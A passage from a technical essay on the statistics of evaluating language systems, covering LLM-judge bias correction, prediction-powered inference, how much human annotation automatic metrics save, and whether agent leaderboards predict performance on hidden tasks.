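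The correction's main advantage is that the labelled answers don't have to come from the model under test. It still works if the labelled sample contains a different share of correct answers from the tested model's output, provided the judge's error rates are the same. But those rates can easily change. Suppose a new model has a true accuracy of 55% and writes more convincing wrong answers, of which the judge rejects only 60%. The judge reports 67.5%, which puts this model ahead of the one with 60%, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 68%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers. This helps only with differences someone has thought to measure, so a developer should label at least some answers from every important new model.

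### Prediction-powered evaluation

When the labelled answers are a random sample of the output under test, there is a more efficient way to use them. *Prediction-powered inference* averages the judge's scores over the unlabelled answers and uses the labelled ones to estimate how far the judge is off:

$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\overline{\text{judge}}_{\text{unlabelled}}+\overline{(\text{human}-\lambda\,\text{judge})}_{\text{labelled}}$$

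The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. At $\lambda=0$, only the human labels count. For any fixed $\lambda$, the judge's average bias appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. With the best $\lambda$, $L$ labelled answers and $U$ unlabelled ones, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{human})}{L}\left(1-\frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2\right)$$

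where $r$ is the item-level correlation between the judge and people. The judge in the example has an $r$ of about 0.71, so the same 200 labels and 1,000 judged answers go further.

| Method | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 2 points too high | 1.5 points |
| Human labels alone | none | 3.5 points |
| Correction for error rates | none | 4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered | none | 2.6 points |

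The uncorrected judge's typical error here, counting both bias and noise, is about 2.5 points, slightly less than the prediction-powered estimate's. This is because the judge's bias happens to be small for a model with a true accuracy of 60%. For a model with a true accuracy of 20%, the bias would be 14 points, and detecting it would require human labels.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method to comparisons between translation systems, replacing each score in the formula with the difference between two systems' scores on the same text. When unlabelled texts are plentiful, the variance falls by a fraction $r^2$, where $r$ is now the correlation between the human and metric differences for one pair of systems. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, $r^2$ is also the share of human ratings that the metric saves.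 Gao and colleagues propose ranking metrics by the average of this share over all pairs of systems, which they call the *prediction-powered saving ratio*.

The savings were small, even for metrics with excellent system-level correlations. These are some of the results for English–German translations from the 2022 WMT competition.

| Metric | System-level $r$ | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX, version with the highest saving | 0.939 | 15.5% |
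| MetricX, version with the highest $r$ | 0.972 | 13.6% |
| COMET-20 | 0.964 | 9.1% |
| YiSi-1 | 0.897 | 3.8% |
| BERTScore | 0.818 | 3.3% |
| BLEU | 0.685 | 1.3% |

For English–Chinese in 2023, CometKiwi had a system-level $r$ of 0.992, but it would have reduced the number of ratings needed by only 18.6%, for example from 1,000 to about 814. The reduction depends on how well the metric tracks differences on individual texts, which a correlation between averages hardly measures.

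Gao and colleagues also tested confidence intervals computed without any human ratings. They treated the average difference in human ratings over the full dataset as the truth, then computed intervals from samples of the dataset. With GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, the metric-only intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

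People should rate both systems' outputs for the same texts, because using different texts more than doubled the variance in their experiments on the 2022 English–German data. With very few labels, the standard test also finds false differences too often, because it estimates $\lambda$ and the variances from those labels. In their simulations with 20 labelled texts, it found a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test largely avoided this.

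The saving ratio is a narrower measure than a correlation. Because it squares $r$, a metric that consistently rates the worse translation higher can still get a high ratio. This makes sense if human labels will correct the metric, but not if the metric will be used alone. The evidence also comes only from translation, though a developer in another field can compute the ratio from any set of outputs with both human and metric scores.

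### When a biased metric beats a small human study

If the human study is small, a biased metric can be a better choice than unbiased human ratings. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, point out that an average of human ratings is unbiased but noisy, while a metric is biased but hardly varies from one set of texts to another. Deciding which of two systems is better requires only the sign of the difference between them, and a small, steady bias may get the sign wrong less often than a lot of noise does.

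Wei and Jia tested this on 1,324 pairs of systems translating into English, from the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2019. BERTScore disagreed with the human order on 10.2% of pairs. Using resampling, they estimated that it would still be wrong on 8.6% with unlimited texts and noise-free human ratings. On average, BERTScore was as accurate as a human study with 600 ratings per system, so a team with fewer ratings than that would have made fewer mistakes by using BERTScore.

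A simple model shows what determines the break-even point. Suppose single ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each system gets $n$ of them, so the difference between two systems has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If the metric's bias in the difference is typically $\tau$ points on the human scale, the human study is more accurate when

$$n>\frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 25 points on a 100-point scale, a break-even point of 600 ratings means a typical bias of about 1.4 points. Doubling the bias would lower the break-even point to 150.

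The advantage therefore disappears when the metric's bias is large. On 136 pairs of summarisation systems, ROUGE was wrong about 30% of the time, and the worst metric was wrong 39% of the time. Almost all of this error came from bias, so running the metrics on more summaries would not have helped.

It can also disappear when the systems change. The figure of 600 ratings is based on BERTScore's average bias on translation systems from 2016 to 2019. The bias could be much larger for a system tuned to score well on the metric, or for an unfamiliar type of system. The break-even point is also wrong if the human ratings used to measure the bias are biased. Wei and Jia assume these ratings are unbiased, but note that professional linguists and crowd workers score translations differently.

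Systems of similar quality are the hardest to compare. Wei and Jia calculate that reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take at least 10,000 ratings, even from annotators who made no random errors. Few teams can afford that many, so they may have only a metric to rely on. BERTScore differences were significant in more than half of the pairs whose human ratings did not differ significantly. But a significant difference can favor the worse system if the metric's bias is larger than the difference in quality.

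BERTScore can thus be worth 600 human ratings in one analysis and reduce the number needed by only 3.3% in another. Wei and Jia's figure of 600 applies to a team that uses the metric alone and accepts that it will put some pairs in the wrong order however many texts it scores, while Gao and colleagues' 3.3% applies to a team that won't accept any systematic error. A developer comparing dozens of rough drafts can reasonably use the metric alone, but a company publishing a claim about a rival's product needs the human ratings.

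### Predicting how agents will perform later

Benchmarks are often used to predict performance that nobody can observe yet. A company choosing an AI agent to plan maintenance, for example, wants to know how well the agent will handle next year's equipment faults. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues that developers of agent benchmarks should directly test how well their benchmarks predict such performance. It proposes judging a leaderboard by its *predictive validity*, the correlation between its ranking of agents and their ranking on tasks outside the benchmark.

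The paper suggests three tests. The easiest holds back a random part of the benchmark. A harder one ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and tests them on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the tasks, renames the machines or adds irrelevant details.

The paper's main evidence comes from a 2025 competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Public and hidden rankings correlated at $\rho=0.69$ on the planning track (20 teams) and $-0.13$ on the execution track (13 teams). The paper argues that current leaderboards don't transfer well, and it counts a $\rho$ below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests as support. The 0.85 threshold is specific to that claim, so a benchmark that reaches it hasn't met an established standard.

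These two correlations are imprecise because they come from so few teams. A true planning correlation of 0.85 is just within the range the data allow. The execution correlation is clearly below that threshold, but the data are compatible with anything from a reversed ranking to a moderately useful one.

Noise could also explain part of the result. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied. If two rankings each have a reliability of 0.8, their expected correlation is only 0.8 even when the underlying abilities match perfectly, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* would count that correlation as support for its position. A fairer test would compare the public–hidden correlation with the correlation between two random halves of the public tasks. If the halves agree no better than the public and hidden rankings do, the problem is too few tasks, and a longer benchmark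 might solve it.

The correlations also cover a small minority of the 149 teams. If these were the strongest teams, their similar quality would have lowered $\rho$. Planning scores were on average 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones. Teams may have tuned their agents to the public tasks, or the hidden tasks may have been harder. A uniform drop wouldn't change the ranking, but it would matter to a company that requires a minimum success rate.

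Hidden tasks still only approximate real use. To test whether a benchmark's ranking predicts results in real use, a company would record the ranking and the outcome it cares about, such as the share of jobs that need no human repair, before deploying any agents. It would also have to give some supervised work to low-ranked agents, because deploying only the top two would not show whether the rejected ones would have done better.
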